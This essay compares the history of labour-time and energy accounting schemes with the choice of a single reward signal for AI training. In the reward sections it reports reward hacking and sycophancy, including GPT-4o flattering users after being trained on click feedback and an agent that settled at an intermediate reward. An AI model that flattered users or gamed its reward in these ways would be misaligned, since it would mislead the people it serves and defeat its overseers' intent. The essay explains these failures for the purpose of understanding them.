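# What the failure of non-price accounting schemes teaches about choosing an AI objective unit

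## Units of account, exchange rates and objectives

In every economy, people must decide how much of each good to make and what to make it from. Market economies rely largely on money prices for this. Since the early nineteenth century, reformers and governments have looked for substitutes for those prices. The manufacturer Robert Owen issued labour notes, which stood for hours of work. American technocrats in the 1930s proposed energy certificates. Soviet planners drew up material balances, tables that compared a good's supply with its uses, both measured in that good's own physical unit.

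People who build AI systems now face a related choice. Much of the training involves adjusting a system to raise one number, and some people propose that this number should represent human welfare as a whole. Few authors have asked whether the older schemes offer a warning for AI developers, so most of the parallels rest on inference. They are also easy to get wrong, because the description "they tried to measure everything in one unit" fits a market economy as well as it fits Owen's scheme.

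### The unit, the rates and the goal

A unit of account, such as the dollar, the labour hour or the kilowatt-hour, is a common measure in which people record unlike things so that they can add and compare them. An exchange rate is the amount of one thing treated as equal in value to one unit of another, whether a market, a planner or a formula sets it. An objective function is the rule that scores each possible outcome, and an optimiser, such as a planning office, a firm or a training algorithm, looks for the outcome with the highest score.

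Suppose a village can spend the winter in one of two ways. Plan A yields 100 loaves and 10 coats. Plan B yields 60 loaves and 16 coats. Each plan is so far a vector, a list of numbers, and neither beats the other on both counts. To turn each into a scalar, a single number, the village multiplies each quantity by a rate and adds:

total = (value of a loaf × loaves) + (value of a coat × coats)

| How the village counts | Plan A | Plan B | Higher total |
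|---|---|---|---|
| In dollars: loaf 1, coat 5 | 150 | 140 | A |
| In dollars: loaf 1, coat 8 | 180 | 188 | B |
| In coats: one coat worth 5 loaves | 30 | 28 | A |

The choice differs between the top two rows even though the unit is the same. Plan B gives up 40 loaves for 6 extra coats, so it wins whenever a coat is worth more than 6⅔ loaves. Counting in coats instead of dollars at the old rate doesn't change the choice, because every total shrinks by the same factor. The goal can also change while the unit and exchange rate stay fixed. If the village still counts in dollars and values a coat at $5, but wants the highest total among plans that give each of its 15 inhabitants a coat, only plan B qualifies.

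John Stuart Mill argued in *The Principles of Political Economy* that pounds and shillings express values in common terms, as feet and inches do for lengths, and that introducing money into a barter economy doesn't change the relations of goods to one another. The unit need not exist as an object. Mill repeats a report of African peoples who valued each article at a certain number of "macutes", though there was no such thing as a macute.

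A unit can, however, also fix the exchange rates between goods, and labour is the standard example. Mill explains that when Adam Smith and Malthus called labour a measure of value, they meant the labour a thing will buy, whereas Ricardo, who said that labour regulates value, meant the labour needed to produce it. Mill compared confusing the two ideas to overlooking the difference between the thermometer and the fire. If a shop followed Smith and restated its prices in hours of the average wage, customers would have no reason to buy differently. But in an accounting scheme based on Ricardo's quantity, a coat that takes five times as long to make as a loaf counts as five loaves, whatever people would give for it.

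### Prices as exchange rates

A market price is the amount of money exchanged for one unit of a good, so it is a ratio. The economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out in *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange* that people trade a weight of silver for a length of rope, and that every such trade is a ratio of two numbers. If a ton of copper trades for ten tons of iron, "the value of copper" is shorthand for that ratio. Value can't be a property of the copper alone, because the same good can gain value against one good while losing it against another. For example, gold may buy more silver than it used to but less copper.

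The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that exchange ratios arise from the valuations of everyone who takes part in trade. He used tobacco to show what happens when an office overrides them. In his example, a socialist state hands out equal rations, and people freely swap one cigar for five cigarettes. If the office wrongly counts a cigar as three cigarettes, a person who gets the ration in cigarettes receives three, while a neighbour who gets a cigar can trade it for five.

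Mises added that once such rates exist, any good could serve as the unit, and that money is simply the one a monetary economy uses. Money is therefore itself a single scalar unit. A firm that adds up wages, steel and electricity in dollars squeezes them into one number as thoroughly as a planner who adds up hours. The labour and energy schemes departed from markets in how they arrived at the exchange rates: they took them from a technical count of hours or energy, where a market takes them from the offers people accept and refuse. (Economists later worked out another source, shadow prices, which a planner calculates from the optimisation itself.)

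### Rewards as objectives

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries things out and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward function is the objective function that supplies the scores. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), gives a simple one for chess: 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one and 0 for every other position. Like counting in coats in the village example, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number or adding a constant to each changes the numbers but not the preferred way of playing.

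Nobody can write such a rule for "a good answer to this question", so developers learn one from examples, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides this method into three parts: collect human preferences between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict them, then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. A reward model is thus trained on judgements to predict which output people (or another AI) would prefer, and then used as a reward function.

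It gives each answer one scalar score. In the usual form, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer *i* to answer *j* is

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

where r_i and r_j are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point about 73%, a lead of two about 88%. Only the difference counts, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

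These scores contain exchange rates even when nobody sets them explicitly. If the people comparing answers often prefer a warm reply with a small mistake to a curt and correct one, the reward model learns a rate at which warmth makes up for error. Where developers combine several reward signals, they set some of the rates by hand. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the company's considerations, and names the "relative weighting" of the signals as one of the factors that shape the finished model.

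Any such score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the optimiser maximises in place of what people want. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the unobserved true objective as r\* and the proxy as r̃, and call the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap. Reward hacking occurs when training moves a model towards outputs that raise r̃ but lower r\*.

The general tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. His own version was that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Lambert distinguishes this from the more familiar problem of a model memorising its training examples. Under Goodhart's law, the model does get better at what the score measures, but the score never quite measured the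 right thing.

A ChatGPT update shows all of this at a small scale. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training of its model GPT‑4o. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. Results from the company's test suites had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

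OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The clicks were a proxy for whether an answer did the user any good. The model still trained towards higher reward, but the rate at which pleasing the user traded against everything else had changed.

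The problem has since shrunk but not disappeared. According to figures that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 38% of those about spirituality.

### Costs and ends

Labour hours and kilowatt-hours measure the work and energy used to make something, while a welfare score has to measure how good the result is. A planner wants to make the same coat in fewer hours, which assumes that somebody has already decided people should have coats.

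Advocates of planning knew this. In *Anti-Dühring*, Friedrich Engels expected a socialist society to know directly how many hours of labour a steam engine or a bushel of wheat had taken, and to need no concept of "value". But he recognised that to set the plan, society would also have to compare the "useful effects" of different goods with one another and with the labour they required. He gave no method for this comparison, saying only that people would manage it all very simply.

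Mises, on the opposite side of the debate, drew nearly the same line between choosing ends and calculating how to reach them. He held that a society needs no calculation to decide that it would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine than 500 of oil. Calculation starts afterwards, with the search for the cheapest way to get the wine. A single welfare number for AI would have to make the first choice as well, a difficulty that people who only counted labour hours could put off. An objection to labour hours as a record of cost, such as their omission of scarce land, therefore doesn't necessarily apply to a welfare score.

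Reward designers can accidentally reward a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a minimal example in which even a slight mixture of the two does severe damage. An agent starts in a waiting state with a reward of 0, passes through a halfway stage with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and then returns to the waiting state for a long time.

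Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 20, each step at the halfway stage gives −1, and each wait lasts a hundred steps. A full circuit earns 19 in about 102 steps, a little under 0.2 per step. Now suppose the designer changes the halfway reward to +1 because that stage leads to the goal. Staying there scores 1 per step, about five times what the circuit scores, so the agent stays permanently and loses 1 per step under the original reward. Van Roy describes the same behavior in an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. People compared short stretches of play, and a reward function was trained on their choices. The agent trained with that function climbed the ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top.

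Material balances had no common unit. Planners entered steel in tonnes and cloth in metres and could not add the two, so using a single number cannot have caused whatever went wrong. The closest parallel in AI, if there is one, is the proposal to keep several objectives as separate numbers.

### Three meanings of failure

It is common to hear that all these schemes failed, and the word covers three different histories.

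Some schemes faced a strong, perhaps decisive, theoretical objection. Mises argued that calculation in kind, which means planning in physical quantities with no common unit, could work for consumption goods but would fail for machines, materials and half-finished products. Without trade in those, he said, nobody could tell which of two production methods was cheaper. He wrote this in 1920, before the Soviet planned economy existed, so his case rested on its premises. The Polish economist Oskar Lange disputed them in the 1930s, arguing that a planning board could set input prices itself, raising them where it saw shortages and lowering them where it saw surpluses.

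Other schemes were never tried. No country ever ran on energy certificates, so any case for or against them rests on reasoning about how they would have worked.

People tried and abandoned some schemes, including Owen's labour notes and, after some six decades, Soviet planning. These left evidence, but the fact that a scheme ended does not settle why. In a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises, the former Soviet researcher Yuri Maltsev wrote that socialism in practice had completely borne out the 1920 argument. He also wrote that the Soviet government set 22 million prices. The Soviet Union was therefore a long test of prices fixed by officials, and it tells us little about how an economy without prices would work.

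Reward models belong to none of these groups, because developers use them every day and, when one goes wrong, withdraw the resulting model and train again. A single score for human welfare as a whole has so far only been proposed, as the energy certificates were.

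## Labour time as the unit

The hour of labour is an attractive unit for a planner because almost everything people use took work to make, and anyone with a clock can measure work. A loaf, a coat and a steam engine have little else in common. The unit also ties reward to contribution, since someone who works forty hours for the community can claim goods that took forty hours to make, and nobody can live on income from property. Even Mises, who thought the idea unworkable, wrote that if socialism needed an objective unit of value, only labour could conceivably serve.

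Hours also reflect some facts about nature. If people want more wheat and farmers have to plough poorer land, the average bushel takes more hours of work, as Mises granted. Karl Marx further argued that a society that counted hours would use machines that low wages keep out of factories. The economist Allin Cottrell and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott take up this argument in defence of labour accounting (Cottrell and Cockshott, *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, 1993). Suppose a machine takes 100 hours to build and saves 150 hours of work. Society gains 50 hours by building it. A factory owner, however, compares the machine's price with the wages it saves. If workers will do those 150 hours for wages that buy only 75 hours' worth of goods, the owner does better to hire them.

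### Owen's labour exchange

Robert Owen had long called human labour the natural standard of value. In June 1832 his paper *The Crisis* argued that hundreds of thousands of tradespeople had no work, although each could make things the others wanted. They had to sell to a middleman for money before they could buy anything, and money was scarce. Notes that stood for hours of labour would let them trade directly, and the quantity of notes would rise and fall with the quantity of goods.

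Josiah Warren, who had lived in Owen's community at New Harmony in Indiana, ran a "Time Store" in Cincinnati on this plan before Owen tried it. In 1830 the committee of a London co-operative bazaar considered labour notes but declined to issue them, reasoning that nobody could work out the average value of an hour until all co-operative labour passed through one institution. Owen nevertheless opened the National Equitable Labour Exchange off Gray's Inn Road in London on 17 September 1832.

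According to Podmore's biography *Robert Owen* (1906), the valuers priced the materials in pounds, shillings and pence and added the maker's labour at the wage it would earn outside. They divided the total by sixpence, which Owen took as the midpoint between the best and worst hourly wages, and wrote the result on the note as hours. For example, a cabinet-maker who could earn a shilling (twelve pence) an hour might spend 20 hours and 10 shillings' worth of wood on a chest of drawers. The labour would come to 20 shillings and the total to 30 shillings, or 360 pence, so the cabinet-maker would receive a note for 60 hours, with 20 for the wood and 40 for the 20 hours of actual work.

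An "hour" was therefore another name for sixpence. Owen had changed the unit of account but taken the exchange rates for materials and for different kinds of labour from the market. Depositors changed one of those rates. According to Chapman Gibbs, in *The National Equitable Labour Exchange*, the Exchange at first paid women less than men, and many women refused to sell their work until it paid them equally.

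At first, so many depositors came that they blocked the pavement, and within days the managers had to shut the doors to sort and price the stock. In the seventeen weeks to 22 December, people brought in goods valued at 445,501 hours and took out goods valued at 376,166. Some neighbouring shops accepted the notes, as did the toll-keeper on Waterloo Bridge, according to one report.

A tailor soon complained to *The Times* that the Exchange had given him notes worth 32 shillings for a coat whose cloth and trimmings had cost 36. Owen defended the low valuation, saying that it helped the Exchange compete with outside shops and that the notes bought as much as before because the valuers marked everything down alike. Podmore points out that the tailor would have done better to bring the Exchange 36 shillings in cash than to make the coat. A second tailor wrote in to say that he had received full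 market price for a coat and a pair of trousers that were both misfits. Two letters prove little, but they fit the expectation that when a store sets its own prices beside an open market, people will take the work it undervalues to other buyers and bring it goods that nobody else will buy.

The notes were also limited in what they could buy. Chapman Gibbs writes that most of the members were artisans, so the shelves filled with craft goods while food ran short. A baker agreed to supply bread for half notes and half cash. By the spring of 1834 the Exchange was selling groceries for three-quarters cash. One of its clerks, who received his whole salary in notes, wrote to ask for £5 in money because he had rent to pay.

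The Exchange also lost its premises. The leaseholder had lent them free for 1832 and then asked for £1,400. Owen could not agree terms, and the Exchange left in January 1833 at a few days' notice. An audit that July found 9,000 hours' worth of stock missing, which Owen blamed mainly on theft during the move. A group of trade societies took over the management, but deposits kept falling, from an average of about 26,000 hours a week in 1832 to a little over 10,000 in the autumn of 1833 and under 2,500 in February and March 1834. By June the London managers had lost £500, and the Exchange closed that year. The Birmingham branch also closed, though it repaid all its debts and had just over £8 left to give to the local hospital. William Lovett, who had been storekeeper at an earlier co-operative store, blamed the failure of such ventures on religious quarrels, the lack of legal protection against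 theft, and wives who disliked having to buy everything in one shop.

The Exchange hardly used labour values, so we can learn very little about them from its history. The narrower warning for anyone choosing an AI objective, which applies only by analogy, is that you can't tell from a unit's name where its exchange rates came from. Owen's hours contained rates copied from wages, and a score labelled "welfare" could just as easily contain rates learned from clicks.

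### Marx's certificates

Marx rejected such notes, which English translations of his work call "time-chits". He and Engels criticised several versions, including those of John Gray in England and Pierre-Joseph Proudhon in France.

His objection, as Cottrell and Cockshott reconstruct it, starts from the fact that in an economy of separate workshops, nobody knows how much of the work society needed when it is done. A weaver who spends ten hours on cloth that others weave in six has done only six hours of necessary work. Another weaver may be as fast as anyone, but some of his hours are also wasted if buyers already have all the cloth they want. In a market, both weavers find this out when they try to sell their cloth. Notes for hours worked would pay them for the wasted hours too.

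Marx also thought that prices had to depart from labour cost for production to adjust. When cloth is short, its price rises above its labour cost, weaving becomes unusually profitable, and capital moves into the trade until the shortage ends. If a rule holds every price at labour cost, nothing draws the capital in, and shortages and gluts persist.

Yet Marx himself proposed labour certificates in his *Critique of the Gotha Programme* of 1875. Society would first set aside part of its product for replacing worn-out machinery, new investment, administration, schools, health care and people unable to work. If that took 15 of a worker's 40 hours, the worker would receive a certificate for 25 and could use it to get consumer goods that had taken 25 hours to make. The store would then cancel the certificate. Nobody could pass it on or use it to buy a factory or hire workers, so it couldn't become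 capital.

Cottrell and Cockshott think Marx's scheme escapes his own objection, because under common ownership a plan settles beforehand what work society needs, and no market has to confirm it afterwards. The economist Terence Hutchison disagreed. He praised Engels for seeing how much competitive prices do, but argued that the same insight undermined what Marx and Engels proposed in their place. Hutchison seems closer to the truth on this point. Under common ownership, a planning office can still order too much cloth or too little. If cloth always costs six hours in certificates, the mistake appears as unsold rolls or a queue, and the planners need a rule for responding, which Marx's sketch doesn't provide.

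### The Soviet search for a unit

Between 1918 and 1921, as civil war and inflation destroyed the rouble, Bolshevik economists argued over what should replace it. Tartarin (1980) groups their proposals under the three units in his title, *Le blé, le temps, l'énergie* (wheat, time and energy).

Stanislav Strumilin was the best-known advocate of labour time as the unit. In 1920 he proposed the *tred*, short for the Russian for "labour unit", as the common measure for planning, but the Central Statistical Administration could not manage the calculations.

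M. N. Smit and S. Klepikov worked on energy as the unit, and Nikolai Bukharin, one of the party's leading theorists, supported the idea. He wrote in 1921 that people already expressed wheat, beet and potatoes in calories, so all useful products must be comparable as energy. Nobody had yet done this for other goods, but he thought it was enough to know that it was possible. Tartarin finds this astonishingly naive. People have tastes, food is more than calories, and a planner who maximised useful energy would ignore which goods supplied it.

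Tartarin links the wheat unit to the movement to pay wages in goods, which A. Z. Gol'tsman wrote about, and to Alexander Chayanov. Chayanov's accounting without money belongs with planning in kind.

The state's actual practice was much messier than any of these. A decree of August 1918 told state enterprises to hand their output to central boards and settle by book entry, but the entries were in roubles. As inflation made rouble figures meaningless, accountants went back to pre-war price lists or simply recorded who had delivered what. By January 1921 the government had abolished payments between state bodies, along with rent and fuel charges for state workers. But rations never covered people's needs. Estimates from the time suggest that by the end of 1919 townspeople got only about half of what they lived on through official channels. The rest came from the black market, from traders who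 carried sacks of food in from the countryside, and from goods stolen at work.

On those markets people chose their own units, such as rye, flour, salt, sunflower oil and cloth. The "rye-rouble" spread from the peasants to the fuel and timber industries, which kept their accounts in it until 1922 and converted to paper roubles at the current price of rye. So a grain unit did come into use, but as a kind of money. A load of timber was "worth" a sack of rye if it would trade for one, however much rye had gone into feeding the loggers.

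The Soviet Union therefore never tested labour accounting. In 1960 its economists did calculate some labour values from their first input–output table, which showed how much each industry used of every other industry's product. But the table distinguished only 157 products, far too few to plan with.

### When hours match prices

Had Strumilin's statisticians succeeded, they would have had to count indirect labour as well as direct. The hours in a coat include the tailor's, the weaver's, and a share of those that went into the loom. Cottrell and Cockshott write this as

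v_i = λ_i + a_i1 v_1 + a_i2 v_2 + … + a_in v_n

where v_i is the total labour in one unit of good *i*, λ_i is the labour spent on it directly, and a_ij is the amount of good *j* used up in making it. There is one such equation for every good, so a planner who knows all the λs and a's can solve for all the v's together.

Now suppose that everybody earns the same hourly wage w and that competition drives every price down to cost. Then

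p_i = w λ_i + a_i1 p_1 + a_i2 p_2 + … + a_in p_n

These are the same equations with every v multiplied by w, so p_i = w v_i. The wage cancels out of any ratio:

p_i / p_j = v_i / v_j

If prices are proportional to labour time, a coat that takes five times as much labour as a loaf costs as much as five loaves. In that economy, Owen could have counted the actual hours worked and arrived at market prices.

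The result depends on strong assumptions. Labour has to be uniform, and it has to be the only scarce input that people can't produce. Each process must yield a single product, because when a shepherd's hours produce both wool and mutton, counting the hours doesn't show how many belong to each. The hours per unit must not change with the scale of production. Interest must be zero, so that an hour worked ten years ago adds no more to a price than one worked today. Under these assumptions, demand determines how many coats people make but not how many loaves a coat trades for. If any assumption fails, demand can affect relative prices too, and a count of hours contains no information about what people want.

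Mises attacked the assumption that only labour is scarce. His example has two goods, P and Q, and a raw material *a* that takes one hour per unit to extract. He gave no figure for the scarcity of *a*, so the 3 in the bottom row is only an illustration.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of direct labour | 8 | 9 |
| Units of *a* used | 2 | 1 |
| Cost if *a* counts as 1 hour | 10 | 10 |
| Cost if *a* counts as 3 hours | 14 | 12 |

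If *a* is scarce, one more unit may be worth 3 hours, because it would save 3 hours of work elsewhere. Once that is counted, P takes more labour than Q. A planner who counts only the labour that goes into each good gets 10 hours for both, and has no reason to choose Q where either would do.

Cottrell and Cockshott's partial answer is that the planner could value *a* by the labour needed to get the next unit instead of the average one. If the next deposit yields *a* at 3 hours a unit, the labour accounts also show 14 and 12. This works as long as there is a next deposit. When the stock is fixed, no amount of work produces another unit, so its value in hours is undefined. They suggest that planners then fund research into substitutes and charge those hours to the goods that use up *a*. They admit that no simple algorithm can determine how much research to do, so somebody has to choose the budget,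 and that choice sets the exchange rate between *a* and labour.

The same algebra works for inputs other than labour. If we replace λ_i with the electricity, steel or wheat that goes directly into each good, the equations give the good's total electricity, steel or wheat content. The only requirement is that the input is used, directly or indirectly, in producing every good. Cottrell and Cockshott acknowledge this in a footnote and refer readers to other authors for a defence of choosing labour.

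Suppose a loaf takes 1 hour of work and 2 kilowatt-hours from a dam of fixed size, while a coat takes 5 hours and 4 kilowatt-hours. A coat is worth 5 loaves if only labour is scarce, and 2 if only power is scarce. If both are scarce, the ratio falls between 2 and 5, depending on how many kilowatt-hours an hour of work is worth. If an hour is worth one kilowatt-hour, for example, the coat comes to 9 units and the loaf to 3, so a coat is worth 3 loaves. Counting hours or kilowatt-hours cannot determine that rate of exchange between labour and power.

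Saving labour matters ethically in a way that saving electricity does not, because hours of work are hours of somebody's life. But that is no reason to expect goods to be scarce in proportion to the labour they require.

### Skill and waiting

Accounting in labour time requires a way to compare an hour of surgery with an hour of sweeping. Marx held that skilled labour counts as a multiple of simple labour. Mises replied that any multiple would be arbitrary without a market for the products, and that wages could not be used to set it because they too were produced by the market.

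Cottrell and Cockshott propose treating a skill like a machine, which takes labour to make and wears out over time. Suppose it takes 10,000 hours of studying and teaching to train a surgeon, who then works for 50,000 hours. Each hour of work uses up 0.2 hours of training and so counts as 1.2 hours. Because the teachers needed training as well, the planner must repeat the calculation with corrected figures until the figures converge. For workers who have the same training but differ in output, Cottrell and Cockshott would use productivity grades, perhaps assigned by the workers and their colleagues.

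This answers Mises for any skill that most people could learn, but not for rare talent. If only one trainee in twenty becomes a fine surgeon, that person's hours are scarce in the way that *a* is, and the length of the training doesn't measure that scarcity. Grading works well enough between two bricklayers, because anyone can compare their walls, but grading a surgeon against a teacher requires judging what their work is worth to others, which was Mises's point. Owen avoided that judgement by copying wages.

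Labour time also ignores when the work was done. Suppose a batch of bread baked last week and a cask of wine laid down ten years ago each took ten hours to make. At 5% interest, the hours in the wine are equivalent to 16.3 hours today, because the workers could have spent them on something that would have been useful in the meantime. In 1972 the economists Paul Samuelson and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed correcting labour values for this by multiplying inputs by (1 + b)(1 + g) for each period since the work was done, where b is the rate at which technical progress saves labour and g is the growth rate of the labour supply. With b at 2% and g at 1% a year, labour from thirty years ago counts for about 2.4 times as much as labour today.

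Cottrell and Cockshott accept that planners could discount labour hours by date, but they expect the errors from using plain hours to be small for most goods. For very long projects, they doubt discounting itself. At 5%, 100 hours of work due in fifty years counts as about 9 hours now, so the work of dismantling a nuclear power station has almost no effect on the decision to build it. They would rather leave such cases to open judgement. Designers of AI systems face the same issue when they discount future rewards. The objection to discounting is fair, but adding up hours without regard to date also applies a discount rate of zero.

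### A scheme for computers

Cottrell and Cockshott's full proposal combines Marx's certificates with two later ideas: Lange's method of adjusting prices by trial and error, and Strumilin's view that in a well-balanced socialist economy, every line of production should create the same usefulness per unit of labour.

People earn certificates for the hours they work, less tax. The planners set an output for each consumer good and mark the good with its labour content. A marketing authority then raises the price of whatever runs short and lowers the price of whatever piles up, until sales roughly match output. The planners then compare each price with the labour content. If a coat contains 5 hours of labour and sells for 7, the ratio is 1.4 and the next period's plan calls for more coats. If a hat contains 3 hours and sells for 2.4, the ratio is 0.8 and the plan calls for fewer. When wool and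 mutton come from the same sheep, the planners compare the combined price with the combined labour. They should drop any product whose price would stay below its labour content at every scale of output.

The old objection that labour times are impossible to calculate no longer holds. Cottrell and Cockshott assumed an economy with 10 million products and a mid-1980s supercomputer. Solving the labour equations by the standard method would have taken about 1.5 million years. But a typical product uses perhaps a hundred others directly, so nearly all the coefficients in the equations are zero. A program that skips the zeros and improves a rough answer over twenty rounds would have finished in 17 minutes. Faster computation doesn't solve the problem of collecting accurate figures. Cottrell and Cockshott suggest a network of personal computers, one in each enterprise, but the people who enter the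 figures may have reasons to distort them.

The scheme also fills the gap in Marx's sketch. By letting consumers set prices, it gives planners a rule for dealing with too much cloth. However, Mises's challenge was about materials and machines, which Cottrell and Cockshott still value by labour alone.

Suppose the supply of *a* in Mises's example is fixed, and limits output so that P sells for 14 hours and Q for 12. If *a* is worth 3 hours a unit, those prices are right and output should stay as it is. But the planners find ratios of price to labour time of 1.4 and 1.2, so under their rule they should expand both goods, and P more urgently, although P uses twice as much *a*. Cottrell and Cockshott call the ratios a guide, not a mechanical rule, and Cockshott has written a planning algorithm that respects fixed stocks. It would stop the planners from allocating more *a* than exists. To decide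 which good should get the last units, however, they would still need a value for *a* that reflects its scarcity. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had shown decades earlier how to calculate such a value from the plan itself.

The case against labour accounting depends partly on the standard applied. Cottrell and Cockshott reasonably object that Mises accepted market prices despite their serious defects, because they were good enough for practical life, but rejected labour accounting for two defects. A country that used Cottrell and Cockshott's method might manage tolerably with a few corrections for scarce materials, but none has tried. They argue that the Soviet Union could not have done so because adequate computers arrived only in the mid-1980s.

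Cottrell and Cockshott do not want labour time to decide everything. Citizens would vote on how much labour goes to investment and public services, and could reject a project on environmental grounds even if it saved labour. The two writers see no need to measure environmental effects and labour time in a common unit, and regard socialism's ability to leave such questions to political judgement as a virtue.

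## Energy as the unit

The algebra that turns labour hours into prices works for any input that every good requires. Energy meets that condition even more clearly than labour, because an automatic factory may have no workers but still needs power. A few Soviet economists considered energy units around 1920. The idea briefly became a craze in the United States, where, in the three months from December 1932, *The New York Times* printed more than a hundred articles about a movement called Technocracy.

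Its leader, Howard Scott, blamed the Depression on the "Price System", by which he meant any economy that trades goods according to their value, including the Soviet one. Scott (1933) argued in *Thermodynamic Interpretation of Social Phenomena* that nobody can measure value, because it is only the force of people's desires. Engineers can measure energy, and every machine and living thing uses it.

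### The energy certificate

Technocrats wanted engineers to run North America as a single industrial plant. Technocracy Inc.'s *The Energy Certificate* (1938) proposed that these engineers continuously record how much energy the continent converted. They would subtract the energy needed to run, repair and expand industry and to provide public services such as health care, local transport and basic housing, then issue certificates for the rest.

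Suppose the continent converts 1,000 units of energy in one period and uses 600 for industry and public services. Leaving aside the allowance for people under 25, if it has 100 adults, each gets certificates for 4 of the remaining 400 units. Men and women would get equal shares, regardless of their work. Human muscle supplied less than 2% of the energy in use, so the planners left it out of the accounts.

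Only the person named on a certificate could spend it, and only on consumer goods and services. Certificates would expire at the end of the period, which Scott put at two years and the 1938 pamphlet at 14 or 15 months. Technocracy Inc.'s *Energy Accounting* (1955) explained why money would not work. Suppose a government hands out $200 billion to buy $200 billion of goods. Prices may change during the year, and if people save some of the money, goods go unsold and factories cut production. Money also changes hands, so the people best at getting it end up with most of it, and can use it for bribes and eventually to buy control of industry. Marx had restricted his labour certificates for a similar reason.

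In the pamphlet's sample purchase, a blast furnace worker with 13,090 units left buys a pair of shoes for 23. A machine records the shoes' style and size, the time of the sale and the buyer's identity. Planners add up such records across the continent to decide how many shoes to make. Technocracy Inc. mentioned as a further advantage that officials could trace a person's movements from the purchases.

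The records would show what people bought, which is not always what they wanted. If a depot stocks 500 pairs and sells them all, the record shows 500 sales however many people left empty-handed. The price stays at 23 units, so it doesn't reflect the unmet demand either.

Technocracy Inc. answered that the depot would never run out. It stated that the certificate was "not applicable to any society operating under scarcity conditions", and compared the coming abundance to air, which nobody trades because there is plenty for everyone. But nobody issues certificates for air either, so the scheme makes sense only if energy is scarce enough to ration and nothing else is. In that special case, an energy count would give the right exchange rates anyway.

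*Technocracy Study Course Supplement to lesson 21* (2010), written by a supporter, concedes that nobody has ever run the scheme and that the energy cost of each item would be an approximation, worked out for a whole batch or model. It also proposes a "consumer profile" for every citizen, which would qualify hunters for guns and pilots for flying, and notes that markets now settle such matters mainly through income. With equal incomes and no prices, somebody would have to decide who gets such goods.

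Technocrats were also unsure whether to minimize or maximize energy use. Scott wrote that physical wealth consists in wearing out a car, not in owning one, and Technocracy Inc. boasted that North Americans used more energy per head than anyone else. Yet it also wanted maximum efficiency. An engineer who halves the energy needed to make a shoe improves efficiency but lowers the energy use per head that the movement was proud of.

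### What conservation guarantees

The best argument for an energy unit comes from physics. A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy in every country and every decade. Because energy is conserved, a government can't create a kilowatt-hour by decree the way it can print banknotes. If the certificates have to match a meter reading, total purchasing power can grow only when the economy converts more energy. This would have appealed to Russians who watched the rouble collapse after 1917.

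But the conservation law doesn't limit the number of certificates. An office could issue twice as many as the meter readings justify, and since every price is fixed in energy, the result would be shortages instead of higher prices. The advantage over paper money is that anyone with access to the meters could catch the office doing it.

Energy is also an odd thing to count because its total never changes. As Berndt (1978) pointed out in *Aggregate Energy, Efficiency and Productivity Measurement*, this means nobody can measure consumption by how much energy has gone. People use up energy's capacity to do work, which can differ greatly between equal amounts of energy. The air around a house, for example, holds an enormous amount of energy that can hardly heat a room.

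For heat, the difference depends on temperature. In surroundings at temperature T₀, a unit of heat at temperature T can do at most

1 − T₀/T

units of work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. If the surroundings are at 20 °C, a joule of heat from steam at 500 °C can do up to 0.62 joules of work. A joule from water at 40 °C can do about 0.06. A planner who counts both as one joule is wrong by a factor of ten.

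Berndt's example is an oil furnace that delivers 60% of its fuel's heat to a house as air at 43 °C when it is freezing outside. In those surroundings, each unit of heat at 43 °C can do at most 0.136 units of work, and 0.60 × 0.136 is about 0.082. An ideal device could therefore have warmed the house with about 8% of the work that the fuel could have done. This ratio is about 20% for an engine-driven heat pump.

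Counting available work instead of energy corrects this error, and many engineers prefer it. It still doesn't capture everything that makes one joule more useful than another. A kilowatt-hour can do the same work at three in the morning as at six in the evening, but people want electricity more in the evening. Power companies therefore pump water uphill at night and let it run down through turbines the next day, even though they lose energy at every step.

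So even an economy that cared about nothing but energy would need exchange rates between kinds of energy.

### The energy cost of energy

After the 1973 oil shock, American politicians worried that some new energy sources might use more energy than they produced. In the Federal Nonnuclear Energy Research and Development Act of 1974, Congress told the government to analyse and consider each proposed technology's potential to produce net energy at commercial scale. Net energy is the output minus the energy spent to get it, and the Act made it one consideration rather than the deciding test.

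Oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated, was the disputed case. In June 1974 *Business Week* reported that Texaco had decided against bidding for shale leases because producing the oil would use almost as much energy as the oil supplied. Texaco denied this two weeks later, but the denial got much less attention.

A mid-1970s appendix to a federal study, *The Application of Net Energy Analysis to Synthetic Fuels*, gives figures for a hypothetical plant producing 100,000 barrels a day. They come from the oil company ARCO, and researchers at a workshop in California had shown that the answer depends on what counts as an input:

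| Energy counted as input | Energy out ÷ energy in |
|---|---|
| Only energy bought from outside | 8.8 |
| Also the shale oil that the plant burns itself | 2.6 |
| Also the shale that it leaves unrecovered | 0.75 |

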